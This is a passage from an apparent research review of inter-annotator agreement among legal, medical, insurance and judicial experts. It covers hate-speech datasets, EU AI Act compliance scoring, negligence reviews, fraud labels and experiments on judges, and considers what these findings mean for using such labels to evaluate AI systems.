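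Agreement also varied between pairs of annotators. The criminology student and the European law graduate reached kappas of 0.59 under Italian law and 0.61 under British law. The criminal law candidate agreed less with both of them, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.39 under those two laws. The candidate's training was closest to the question, but a majority vote would often have overruled the candidate. The other two may have been right, but the agreement scores are not evidence of that.

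Luo and colleagues (2023) built another dataset with labels from legal experts, which Korre and colleagues contrast with their own. Luo's experts used 11 definitions of hate speech from the Canadian Criminal Code, the Human Rights Code and various policies on hateful conduct. A text counted as a violation if it met any of these definitions.

Under that rule, two experts can both answer "violates" while applying different definitions, one of which may come from a policy that isn't law. The label is useful for moderating a platform but can't replace a judgment that the text was unlawful. Luo and colleagues, unlike Korre and colleagues, allowed the answer "unclear", but a tester would still have to ask whether the facts or the law were unclear.

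### Missing context

One of the tweets in Korre and colleagues' sample read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two annotators thought that a call for deportation did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered the tweet's timing, the political climate and the hashtag's reference to the US-Mexico border wall, and concluded that the tweet was prosecutable. Korre and colleagues don't think either side has to be wrong. They suggest that the guidelines should have specified whether to take the political background into account.

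This seems right for that tweet, where the annotators differed about which evidence they were allowed to use. An instruction would have settled that question, but two annotators who both considered the border wall could still disagree about whether the tweet incites violence. Korre and colleagues name incitement to violence as the main criterion in all of these judgments and the hardest to assess from a short text.

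German law is more settled on similar slogans. Zufall and colleagues write in the 2020 paper that "Refugees out!" is not in itself a call for arbitrary measures and that freedom of expression covers it. The experts behind another German dataset also judged a slogan demanding that foreigners, Turks and Muslims leave to be lawful when it stands alone. A lawyer who knows this doctrine doesn't have to decide from first principles what the slogan incites. A German panel may therefore agree unanimously about words that would divide a panel in a country without such a doctrine.

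The second dataset comes from *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025). Six prosecutors who deal with reported hate comments every day labelled 351 comments. Some comments couldn't be judged from the text alone. One used a Nazi-era slogan that wishes death on the communist "Red Front", and Kums and colleagues explain that nobody could reach a definite legal judgment on it without the commenter's profile and history. By contrast, they treat a Hitler salute in a comment as always an offence.

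Panel members who see only the text of such a comment can each fill in the missing history, in which case they may disagree, or they can all assume there is none and agree on a label that the author's profile might overturn. Higher agreement is a poor goal in the second case. The tester should first find out whether the AI system being checked had access to the profile, because if it did, the system and the panel are judging different evidence.

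Kums and colleagues also made the question easier by sorting the offences into three broad classes: banned political material, incitement and threats, and defamation and insult. One comment called the German chancellor "corrupt", which points to malicious gossip, and a "puppet pig", which is an insult. These are separate offences in the same class, so labellers didn't have to choose between them. This grouping is sensible if the question is only whether the comment was criminal, but it would hide a real disagreement from someone who needed to know what to charge.

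After a workshop with the prosecutors, the researchers wrote a guideline, and two groups of students and academic staff used it to label another 839 comments. Before discussion, agreement among these students and staff was 0.608 in one group and 0.811 in the other, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters). This shows that people without a legal career can agree more than Korre and colleagues' annotators did, if experienced lawyers have already settled many of the recurring questions.

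Without that preparation, amateur labels were much less reliable. Students from non-legal fields had marked many of the comments as illegal in older datasets, and the new labels differed substantially from theirs. Kums and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of legal expertise, but add that the task itself is hard.

### Documents judged against a new law

Compliance officers usually compare long documents, rather than single sentences, with rules that contain many requirements. Of the studies here, *AIReg-Bench* comes closest to that work. It reported an alpha of 0.651 for compliance with the EU's AI Act. The researchers used a language model to write 120 extracts from technical documentation for fictional AI systems in high-risk uses such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. They steered a third of the extracts towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle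 violation of one of five articles of the Act.

The six legal experts attended a training session and were asked to study the Act for an hour before starting. They were told to spend about 20 minutes on each extract and to judge it only against the article in question, not against general ideas of good practice. They could consult outside sources. They scored each extract from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high) and wrote a short justification. They were also told not to default to 3 when they felt uncertain.

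Two of the experts accounted for much of the disagreement. One scored low by an average of 0.917 points, and the other scored high by an average of 0.600. Without these two, alpha would rise to 0.786. The researchers were right to keep them in the analysis, because removing the members who disagree most makes almost any panel look more reliable.

Disagreement is fairly harmless when one expert is consistently stricter than another. If both rank the extracts in the same order, a tester can adjust for each expert's average score, as long as they have seen comparable material. The two may understand the law in the same way and differ only in how much doubt they tolerate before lowering a score. An AI system's stated probabilities can also be consistently too high or too low, and a tester can adjust them in the same way.

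The most disputed extract described a credit-scoring system, and the experts rated whether it met Article 9, on risk management. One expert gave it a 1 and the other two gave it a 5. Even a full-point adjustment would leave them three points apart. The panel's average of 3.7 would suggest moderate confidence in compliance, although none of the experts held that view.

The experts could also mark an extract as difficult to assess, but they rarely did. The researchers suspect that the experts struggled to recognise which cases were hard. If so, one lawyer finding a case easy isn't a reliable sign that other lawyers would agree, so a tester has to collect their opinions too.

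The Act gave the experts little guidance. When they did the work in 2025, no court had interpreted it, and the technical standards that would spell out its requirements did not yet exist. The prosecutors who judged posts under section 130, by contrast, could draw on decades of rulings about what counts as incitement.

### What separates high from low agreement

| Study | Labellers | Material and law | Agreement |
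|---|---|---|---|
| Zufall and colleagues, first study | Prosecutors from one centre | 156 invented posts, German section 130 | Kappa described as high |
| Zufall and colleagues, full dataset | Two laypeople and one lawyer | 1,000 posts (101 for the lawyer), EU minimum standard | Kappa 0.52 to 0.70 on elements, 0.33 to 0.43 on "punishable" |
| Korre and colleagues | Three people with different training | 100 tweets under three national laws | Average kappa 0.19, 0.42 and 0.43 |
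| Kums and colleagues, second phase | Two groups of students and academic staff | 839 comments, three classes of German offences | Fleiss' kappa 0.608 and 0.811 |
| *AIReg-Bench* | Six law students, graduates and lawyers, three per document | 120 extracts, EU AI Act | Alpha 0.651 |

The agreement figures in the last column are not a sound basis for ranking these studies, because the labels were distributed differently. The experts in *AIReg-Bench* used the full range of a five-point scale, with 141 of the 360 scores at 1 or 2 and 154 at 4 or 5. In Zufall and colleagues' full dataset, only about 4% of posts were ultimately labelled punishable, which makes a high kappa much harder to reach. The higher figure for the new AI Act therefore doesn't show that it produces more agreement than the old offence of incitement.

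Comparisons within a study are more informative because most other things are constant. Korre and colleagues changed only the law, and average kappa more than doubled between Greek law and the other two. Zufall and colleagues changed the instructions, and laypeople were more consistent when they had the decision tree. Both the wording of a law and the written criteria for applying it therefore seem to affect agreement, although the evidence about criteria comes from people with no legal training.

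The evidence that shared training improves agreement is weaker. The prosecutors agreed well, unlike Korre and colleagues' mixed group, but they also judged different posts and applied a single familiar statute, in their own language, with a settled body of case law. Any of these differences could account for the gap. Within the mixed group, the two members who agreed most came from different fields. A fair test would give the same posts to several prosecutors from one office, several from other offices and several defence lawyers.

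The wording of the question may matter as much as who answers it. The prosecutors decided what was "punishable", Korre and colleagues' annotators decided what was "prosecutable", and the experts on the AI Act judged how probable compliance was. "Prosecutable" is the loosest of these, and annotators may have disagreed about some of the tweets because they read the word differently.

Published figures may also overstate agreement on legal panels in general. Korre and colleagues cite work by Braun (2023) and by Wacholder and colleagues (2014) on the subjectivity of legal labelling, and add that researchers often don't report agreement at all. If researchers are more willing to publish a good figure than a bad one, typical agreement is lower than the published figures. Users of a dataset that includes only one final label per case can't check how much its labellers agreed.

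Some apparent disagreement between lawyers may come from each lawyer's own inconsistency. A lawyer who would label the same tweet differently next month will sometimes differ from a colleague who holds the same view of the law. The experts for *AIReg-Bench* had instructions to reread each finished batch and check whether their standards had drifted, which might reduce this inconsistency but doesn't measure it. A tester could measure it by slipping a few old cases into a later batch and comparing each expert's two answers.

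## Reviews of real conduct by lawyers, doctors and investigators

Reviewers can read a hateful post directly, but they must work out what happened in a police search or a surgical operation from evidence such as an observer's notes or a hospital record. This makes reviews of real conduct closer to an investigator's ordinary work, but it also makes it harder to tell whether reviewers disagree about what happened or about how to judge it.

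### Police searches

Gould and Mastrofski (2004), in *Suspect Searches*, estimated how often police violate the US Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Researchers watched patrol officers in a medium-sized American city on an illicit drug route, and Gould and Mastrofski assessed the searches against the constitutional standards that applied. The police department was among the more professional in its state and ranked in the top 20% nationwide for hours of training required of recruits. Even so, Gould and Mastrofski judged 30% of the 115 searches unconstitutional. Most of these led to no arrest, charge or citation, so court files would have contained hardly any of them.

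Direct observation is therefore this design's main strength, and police testimony would probably have been a poor substitute. Fyfe (2004) remarks in *Stops, Frisks, Searches and the Constitution* that officers who act in bad faith will rarely admit it on the witness stand.

The 30% figure is rough. With 115 searches, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 39%. Gould and Mastrofski also found that a small number of otherwise model officers, who were engaged in community policing, committed most of the violations. If those officers habitually searched people in the same way, many of the roughly 35 "unconstitutional" labels could depend on a single legal question about their method. A lawyer who answered it differently might arrive at a very different percentage.

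Harcourt describes the 30% as a conservative estimate, which suggests that the coders tended to count doubtful searches as constitutional. That policy is sensible for making a claim about police misconduct that critics can't easily dismiss, but it is less suitable for producing reference labels. An AI system that gave a doubtful search a 50% chance of being unlawful would look wrong against a label of "lawful", even though the label would reflect only the coders' caution.

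Harcourt reports that the coders found violations in 46% of stop-and-frisk searches. In a stop and frisk, an officer briefly detains someone and pats down their clothing for weapons. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) if the officer has reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than an arrest requires. *Following the Script*, an analysis of 4.4 million police stops, argues that courts have never defined how much suspicion is enough, and that the law is no clearer now than just after *Terry*. The coders therefore found the highest rate of violations where lawyers have the least guidance. Officers may really break this rule more often, or the coders may have applied it more strictly than many judges would.

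Fyfe accepts the main finding and calls it atrocious, but says that Gould and Mastrofski need to distinguish better between reasonable and unreasonable searches and to use their terms more carefully. Both criticisms concern how encounters are classified under the law. A stop, a frisk and a full search require different degrees of justification, so a coder who puts an encounter in the wrong category will apply the wrong test to it, even if the observer's notes are good.

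Harcourt, by contrast, assumes that the study's design and findings are valid. He concentrates on a cavity search that the researchers witnessed, and asks whether social scientists who watch unconstitutional searches share responsibility for them. His acceptance of the 30% figure is therefore not evidence that the labels are right. Such evidence would require at least two lawyers to code the same field notes separately, and both would still depend on what the observer had noticed and written down.

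### Negligence in hospital records

Doctors who review other doctors have an advantage over most legal panels, because negligence law refers to the profession's own standard. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) defines negligence as care below "the standard expected of physicians in their community". The article is the first report of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined 30,121 records of patients discharged from New York hospitals in 1984.

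Nurses and records analysts screened the records and flagged about a quarter of them. Two physicians then independently read each flagged record. Almost all the physicians were board-certified internists or surgeons, and the researchers had trained them for the task. They first rated, on a six-point scale, their confidence that medical treatment rather than the underlying disease had caused an injury that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. If their confidence was above 1, they then judged whether there had been negligence. They could consult specialists, and a supervising physician resolved disagreements about whether an injury had occurred. A record counted as showing an injury or negligence if the average confidence was at least 4.

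The researchers estimated that treatment had injured 3.7% of patients and that negligence had caused 27.6% of these injuries. To test the physicians' reliability, a second team reviewed all 318 flagged records from two hospitals again.

| | Injury caused by treatment | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviews found it | 35 | 4 |
| Only one review found it | 34 | 21 |
| Neither review found it | 249 | 293 |
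| Raw agreement | 89% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on the positive label | 0.67 | 0.28 |

Negligence was rare in these records, which lowers kappa. But the last row, calculated from the counts, also shows poor agreement. When one review found negligence, the other agreed only a little more than a quarter of the time.

The two reviews found negligence in 13 and 16 records, and Brennan and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that their estimates for the whole state are accurate. This is reasonable if the mistakes are random and roughly cancel out, though two teams with the same bias would also produce similar totals. Either way, a tester scoring an AI system has to know which records show negligence, and only 4 records appeared on both lists.

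When Brennan and colleagues counted any evidence of negligence, instead of requiring confidence above the halfway point, kappa rose to 0.49. The teams may often have noticed the same weakness in the care and disagreed only about whether it was bad enough to be negligent. However, a lower threshold also makes positive labels more common, which alone can raise kappa. The intraclass correlation, which compares the graded scores directly, was 0.41. Brennan and colleagues add that only two teams took part in this test, and that a pilot study with many sets of physicians had found better agreement on negligence.

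Later work suggests that even the figure for injuries may have been too high. In *The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates*, researchers obtained three independent reviews of 500 records from hospitals in Utah and Colorado. Kappa for injuries caused by treatment was 0.40 to 0.41.

*Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reports a more optimistic result. In the study, 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps from a national database. They agreed more than by chance on whether the care was appropriate and whether there had been human error (p < 0.0001). Their type of practice and years of experience made no apparent difference. The article concludes that anaesthesia is in a very good position to develop widely recognised standards of care.

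The p-value is weak support for that conclusion because it shows that agreement was above zero, not that it was high. With so many reviewers per case, a kappa of only 0.05 would typically produce a p-value that small if all 42 reviewers judged all 48 reports and about half of their verdicts were unfavourable. A tester who relied on one of these anaesthesiologists for labels would want to know how strong the agreement was.

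### When reviewers disagree about the injury

The physicians in the Harvard study considered negligence only if they saw some sign that treatment had harmed the patient. "No negligence" could therefore mean either that the care met the legal standard or that, as a factual matter, it had done no harm.

The counts in the table fit two very different explanations of the 21 disputes about negligence. All 21 could have occurred among the 34 records where the teams disagreed about the injury, which would mean that the teams agreed about the standard of care every time they both found an injury. Or all 21 could have occurred among the 35 records where both teams found an injury, which would mean that they disagreed about the standard in 60% of those records. The truth is probably in between. Brennan and colleagues emphasise the standard, and conclude that physicians find it difficult to judge whether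 a doctor has met it.

Physicians also disagreed about the facts. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians, using records from a random sample of 51 New York hospitals. These reviews concerned only whether treatment had injured the patient. Both physicians found an injury in 757 cases (10%), but they disagreed in the extreme in 971 (12.9%). Counting only these extreme disagreements, agreement on the positive label was at most 0.61.

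The physicians agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat. An infection usually leaves clear evidence in the record, but a reviewer who suspects a missed diagnosis has to imagine what would have happened if the doctor had acted differently, which the record can't show.

One of Brennan and colleagues' examples combines the two questions. A middle-aged man with rectal bleeding had only a limited examination of his bowel, which found nothing. The bleeding continued, but his doctor reassured him. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers attributed this to negligence, which required them to decide whether proper tests would have found the cancer while it was still curable and whether the doctor should have ordered them.

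Two reviewers can disagree about both causation and the standard of care and still give the same overall answer. Suppose the first is 90% sure that earlier tests would have found a curable cancer, and 40% sure that, if so, the care was substandard. The second reviewer's figures are 40% and 90%. Both put the probability of negligent injury at 36%, so a tester who collected only that number would record perfect agreement.

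Individual physicians also differed greatly in how readily they found injuries. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* found that, after adjustment for differences between their cases, the proportion of records in which a physician saw at least slight evidence of an injury ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%. A label from a single physician therefore depends heavily on which physician reviews the record. Physicians with more experience reviewing records tended to agree more, which is a reason to train panel members on practice cases before their labels count.

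Researchers have nevertheless used such labels to evaluate the legal system. The third report of the Harvard study, *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched the physicians' reviews with malpractice claims from across the state to find out how often negligent and non-negligent care led to a claim. It used the physicians' judgments as the standard for whether care was negligent. But if two review teams agree on only 4 of the 25 records that either called negligent, some claims would look baseless according to one team and justified according to the other.

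### Suspected insurance fraud

Insurers label claims to decide which ones to investigate. In *Insurance Fraud*, Derrig (2002) describes an exercise in which four coders read a sample of injury claims from Massachusetts car accidents and judged whether each involved fraud. Each coder suspected fraud in 5 to 10% of the claims, but all four never suspected the same claim.

The coders never unanimously suspected a claim, which is what chance would produce in any sample of ordinary size. If four coders each flagged 10% of claims at random, all four would flag the same claim about once in 10,000. This doesn't prove that the coders were guessing, because smaller groups of them may still have agreed quite often. A rule requiring unanimity would have labelled every claim honest, while a rule requiring only one suspicious coder would have labelled at least 5% fraudulent.

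Part of the trouble may be the word "fraud". Derrig (2010), in *Detecting Suspicious Claims*, calls it "ambiguous, ill-defined" and would restrict it to clear and wilful acts that the law prohibits and that obtain money or something else of value under false pretences. Under this definition, anything that lacks one of these features is abuse. A common form of abuse is buildup, where an injured person exaggerates the injury or has more treatment than it needs. A coder can see the bills and treatment dates in a claim file, but usually has to infer whether the claimant acted wilfully.

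The definition of a suspicious claim can change the number of such claims nearly fivefold, even when one person judges each file. *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Classification Techniques* (Viaene, Derrig and colleagues, 2002) used 1,399 Massachusetts claims from accidents in 1993. After each claim closed, a senior claims manager reviewed the file with all the available information and rated the suspicion of fraud on a scale starting at 0. The manager also described the claim as probably legitimate, buildup only, one of two kinds of opportunistic fraud, or planned fraud.

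| What counts as suspicious | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 or more | 601 | 43% |
| Score of 4 or more | 396 | 28% |
| Score of 7 or more | 123 | 9% |
| Any description except "probably legitimate" | 504 | 36% |
| A description that mentions fraud | 228 | 16% |

According to Viaene and colleagues, experts in the field usually set the threshold at 4. But at least 168 of the 396 claims above it had no description mentioning fraud, so the manager must have considered them padded or even legitimate. An AI system trained on these labels would learn to detect exaggeration as well as fraud, and its "70% likely to be fraud" would mislead a user who took "fraud" in Derrig's strict sense. Massachusetts insurers denied only about 1% of injury claims, which would be about 14 of the 1,399.

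When Derrig and Weisberg developed the suspicion score, they thought of it as the degree or extent of fraud. In *Determinants of Total Compensation for Auto Bodily Injury Liability Under No-Fault* (2004), they instead treat it as a measure of how weak the evidence for a claim seemed to the adjuster, whether because of fraud, buildup or something else. The later interpretation seems better, and it makes the scores risky to use as labels for fraud. An honest person with a sore neck and poor paperwork can have a weak claim, and several adjusters could all give it a high score because of the paperwork.

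The final payment doesn't provide an independent check either. Derrig and Weisberg found that strong suspicion could reduce the total payment by as much as 24%. That reduction doesn't confirm that the suspicions were justified, because adjusters use their doubts as a bargaining tool and would pay less on suspicious claims even if the doubts were mistaken. Fewer than 2% of these claims go through full litigation and a jury trial, so a verdict rarely settles whether the suspicions were right.

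Most suspicions of fraud reported to the Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts did not lead to prosecution. Between 1991 and 2000, insurers, government bodies and the public sent the bureau 17,274 referrals. It accepted 6,684, combined them into 3,349 cases and referred 552 cases for prosecution. By the end of the period, 293 prosecutions were complete, and about 85% of those prosecuted had been found guilty or the equivalent. Derrig calculates that there were around 25 suspected frauds for every provable one.

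The bureau might have dropped a case because the claim was honest, because nobody could prove the fraud beyond a reasonable doubt, or because the conduct was buildup and not a crime. Only in the first case would the person who suspected fraud be wrong about the facts, so it doesn't follow that 24 out of 25 suspicions were false. A panel using such cases would need the reason for each closure as well as the outcome.

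Derrig also mentions a Spanish study that avoided expert opinion by counting a claim as fraudulent if the claimant admitted fraud and the insurer refused payment or cancelled the policy. An admission is better evidence of the facts than an adjuster's suspicion. However, the Spanish researchers did not define fraud, and none of the conduct appears to have led to criminal charges, so the label may not correspond to any offence. The label also misses fraud that claimants did not admit, so the researchers had to use a statistical model to estimate undiscovered fraud, at nearly 5%.

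### Gaps in real files

No hospital record describes everything that happened during treatment. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may have made unrecorded requests for limited care. Two reviewers with the same medical knowledge and the same standard of care could therefore disagree, because one who thought of this possibility might excuse a doctor whom the other would blame. Studies of short texts can't measure this kind of disagreement well.

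Reviews of real files also depend on the steps before a panel sees anything. The analysts who screened the hospital records caught 89% of those that a supervisor would have flagged, so some relevant cases never reached a physician. Physicians would miss any negligence in those cases, even if they agreed about every record they did receive. Hospitals also could not find some records. When the researchers followed up 326 missing records at six hospitals, they recovered 154 and found fewer injuries and less negligence in them than in the main sample, which was reassuring about this source of error.

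Reviewers can also detect only some kinds of conduct from a file. Brennan and colleagues counted negligence only when it led to an injury, because they thought medical records were probably a poor source of information on careless treatment that did no harm. Their reviewers attributed 51% of deaths from treatment to negligence, compared with 22% of the mildest injuries. Worse care may well cause worse injuries, but reviewers may also judge the same care more harshly when they know the patient died.

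### Compliance officers

A bank checking an AI system's ratings of suspicious transactions would probably compare them with its compliance officers' judgments. None of these studies had several compliance officers judge the same transactions, so none directly measured how often such officers agree. This gap is important because how far the bank can rely on the officers' labels depends on how often they agree.

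The insurance studies are the closest comparison because adjusters, like compliance officers, screen large numbers of files for warning signs and send a few for further investigation. It would be risky to assume that compliance officers agree much more than the four coders in Massachusetts did, though differences between the two jobs could raise or lower agreement. Compliance officers apply a lower threshold, which may also be clearer. Shared training and a common list of warning signs might lead them to the same answer.

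But if officers report nearly every alert because they fear missing something, their raw agreement will be high by chance alone. Agreement on the few alerts they dismiss would be more informative. It would also help to know whether they would call the reported transactions unlawful.

A useful study would give officers from several banks the same closed files and ask each what probably happened, whether that would be unlawful, and whether they would report it. It would also ask which missing document, if any, would change their answer. If two officers disagree only because one assumes an unexplained transfer was a family loan, a loan agreement might resolve the dispute. If they still disagree after seeing the agreement, the tester has better reason to think they differ about the law.

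## Experiments that give many experts the same facts

Two compliance officers might disagree about a real transaction because of a missing document. Experimenters can largely rule this out by giving every expert the same account of an invented or adapted case. If the experts still disagree, they probably differ about the law, about how it applies to those facts, or in their own values and habits. Experimenters can also change a single detail, such as the defendant's character, and see whether the answers change.

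### How many civilian deaths are proportionate

The laws of war allow an army to attack a military target even if it expects civilians to die, but not if those deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers call this requirement proportionality. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply it. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the study surveyed 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how many civilian casualties would be legitimate in each.

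The researchers judged the answers on convergence (whether experts gave similar answers), sensitivity (whether the answers responded to the factors that ought to matter) and robustness (whether the answers resisted bias). Unlike the laypeople, the academics and officers did well on sensitivity and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group of experts converged to a reasonable degree, so Statman and colleagues doubt that the principle reliably protects civilians, even when armies try to follow it.

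Experts can do well on sensitivity but badly on convergence. Suppose one expert would accept up to 2 civilian deaths to destroy an ammunition depot and up to 6 to destroy a headquarters, while another would accept 20 and 60. Both treat the headquarters as three times as important as the depot. Yet if a strike on the depot would kill 10 civilians, the first expert will call it unlawful and the second lawful. Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes what is missing as a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths, and says that "Nobody can actually say what this number should be".

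One of the *AIReg-Bench* experts scored consistently lower than the others, and a tester could adjust for that. The same adjustment would be a mistake here, because the experts' disagreement is about how strict to be. A panel might still be useful for comparisons, such as which of two strikes is harder to justify, since the two experts in the example would always agree on that.

The Israel Democracy Institute also reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans in how much they agreed with one another, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. The label and agreement score could therefore depend on which country a tester recruits from.

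A philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. This seems right for borderline numbers, but experts can still recognise clear violations. Statman himself says that everyone knows the intentional killing of civilians is murder. Amichai Cohen, who directs the institute's programme on national security, would focus instead on the steps an army takes before deciding to attack and on its investigation afterwards. A panel might well agree more often about whether a commander checked for civilians than about whether 10 deaths were too many, but it would then be judging the commander's precautions rather than the proportionality of the attack.

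### Political views and targeted killing

An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), examined one possible source of such disagreement. Its participants were 331 Israeli legal experts. About half were law graduates studying for a master's degree, and the rest worked as lawyers in the public and private sectors. Each read one of 16 versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether it was proportionate. The versions combined four goals with four levels of risk to people's rights.

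| Change to the plan | Effect on the chance of a "proportionate" verdict (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The goal is to prevent an attack, not to punish one | +20.0 |
| The attack would be severe | −1.2 |
| The targets are senior | +7.6 |
| The army cannot capture the targets instead | +13.6 |
| The targets' car is outside the city, with fewer bystanders | +23.7 |
| The targets are on a motorcycle, so unintended passengers are less likely | +1.9 |

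The experts responded to the facts broadly as the law requires, but only the effects of 20.0 and 23.7 points were clearly distinguishable from chance. Surprisingly, the severity of the attack made no detectable difference, even though the importance of the goal is central to proportionality.

The experts' politics mattered more than any single fact. Israel's main political divide is between hawks and doves on the Arab-Israeli conflict, and the experts placed themselves on a five-point scale from one to the other. With all other variables at their averages, the chance of a "proportionate" verdict was 90.9% for hawks, 78.1% for the centre and 52.1% for doves. The researchers found no sign that hawks and doves reacted differently to changes in the facts. The two groups seem to have started from different positions and adjusted in much the same way.

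The article calls these political preferences legally irrelevant. Dworkin might disagree, because he thought moral judgment could help settle hard cases, and a dove's opinion about the value of bystanders' lives could be part of that judgment. The experiment measured the experts' politics but could not assign them, so another difference between hawks and doves may explain the gap. For example, they may disagree about facts the plan left out, such as whether killings of this kind prevent attacks.

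Politics also can't explain why doves disagreed with one another. If 52.1% of doves approve of a plan, two doves chosen at random will agree about it only about half the time, slightly less often than a hawk and a dove would. Two hawks would agree 83% of the time. A tester who recruited only doves would not get more agreement, but excluding hawks would still affect how plans were labeled. If panel members vote independently, a majority of five hawks would call the average plan proportionate more than 99% of the time, and a majority of five doves only about 54% of the time.

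Splitting the judgment into steps didn't reduce the influence of politics. The experts answered four questions: whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether the plan infringed rights as little as possible, and whether the benefit justified the harm. When the researchers required a "yes" to all four, fewer plans passed, but the verdicts depended on politics at least as much as the answers to the last question alone did. Zufall and colleagues had more success with their decision tree for hate speech, perhaps because German case law had already defined its terms. The comparison in the Israeli study is limited because every expert answered all four questions, and experts who had seen only the last one might have answered it differently.

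### One appeal, many judges

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. The judges had briefs from both sides, a list of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the statute and an earlier decision of the same court. This was closer to their ordinary work than deciding a case from a paragraph of facts, which judges rarely do.

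The researchers adapted the case from one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and paid officers while knowing that the group was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes. The only point of law on appeal was whether the offence requires aid "specifically directed" at the crimes, and both sides agreed that his aid was not.

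Some judges read about a Croat general who regretted the bloodshed, and others about a Serb nationalist who had mocked the tribunal. These details have no bearing on guilt. The earlier decision also varied. One version included specific direction in its definition of aiding and abetting, which helped the defence, and the other expressly rejected that requirement. Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* lists the votes of all 32 judges with their reasons.

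| General | Earlier decision helps | Judges | Upheld the conviction | After correcting apparent slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful Croat | Defence | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Regretful Croat | Prosecution | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Unrepentant Serb | Defence | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Unrepentant Serb | Prosecution | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Judges given the same file often disagreed. In the second row, they split five to six even after the correction, so two chosen at random would agree less than half the time. But in the last row, all seven voted to convict.

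The judges upheld the Croat's conviction 41% of the time and the Serb's 87% of the time. The earlier decision made no detectable difference, and the judges were slightly less likely to uphold a conviction when that decision helped the prosecution. Law professors the researchers surveyed had expected the earlier decision to matter more than the defendant.

The judges' written reasons give little sign of any of this and instead discuss the statute, the earlier decision and policy. Several judges who disliked the earlier decision dismissed its definition as a passing remark that did not bind them. According to Spamann and Klöhn's abstract, the reasons don't mention the defendants' characteristics. That is nearly true, but one judge who upheld the Croat's conviction referred to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". A tester who asks panel members to justify their labels will learn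 which arguments they find respectable, but perhaps not why they chose those labels.

Written reasons are still worth collecting because they expose mistakes. Three of the 32 judges apparently pressed the wrong button, since their reasons support the opposite vote. Correcting these votes reduces the gap between the two generals from 45 points to 40. Another judge is recorded as voting to acquit but wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment.

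The judges' reasons also show that experts can still argue about the facts when the facts are agreed. Two judges voted to acquit because they thought the general's aid had not contributed enough to the crimes, although the defence had raised only specific direction. A tester should tell the panel which questions are closed, then check the members' reasons to see whether they reopened any.

The 45-point gap between the two generals was an imprecise estimate because it came from only 32 judges, and the gap shrank when the researchers repeated the experiment elsewhere. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, analysed the decisions of 299 judges from seven countries, including 29 of the Americans from the first experiment. They found a gap of nine points, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.06).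 Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. The 45-point gap is therefore probably a large overestimate of how much sympathy usually matters.

The finding that earlier decisions have little influence has held up better. Outside the United States, the researchers added a much stronger precedent, the tribunal's own ruling in the real case with the names changed, which had acquitted a general on the same facts. Judges who received it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges whose precedent supported conviction, and this difference could also be due to chance. However, when Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) analysed the Chinese judges separately in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, they found that precedent did affect those judges' decisions.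 Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law made a difference in the car accident case, and a review by Holste and Spamann (2023), *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, calls the measured effect of law on judges "puzzlingly weak".

These experiments don't show that judges ignore the law. Spamann and colleagues point out that American courts uniformly followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. Lower courts had good reason to comply, since the Supreme Court can reverse them, and everyone understood what the ruling required. The experiments tested a newer question, on which judges had more freedom, and a panel's hardest cases are likely to be similar.

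Of the 299 judges, 81% voted to uphold the conviction, so their majority label as an adjudication panel would have been "guilty". The real appeals court had acquitted. Less than a year later, another panel of that court rejected the reasoning behind the acquittal. The experiment can't show who was right, but a tester who treated the acquittal as ground truth would have marked most of these judges wrong for taking a position that the same court soon adopted.

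Students may be poor substitutes for judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn 2024) compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools who decided the same appeal. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent but not with how sympathetic the defendant was, and the judges' decisions showed the reverse. (The AI model GPT-4o also responded strongly to the precedent when Posner and Saran gave it the appeal in *Judge AI* (2025).) The difference between students and judges is a reason to avoid student labellers if the labels are meant to predict what courts will do. But students who follow precedent and disregard the general's character might do better than the judges if the labels are meant to give the correct legal answer.

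### What a panel should see

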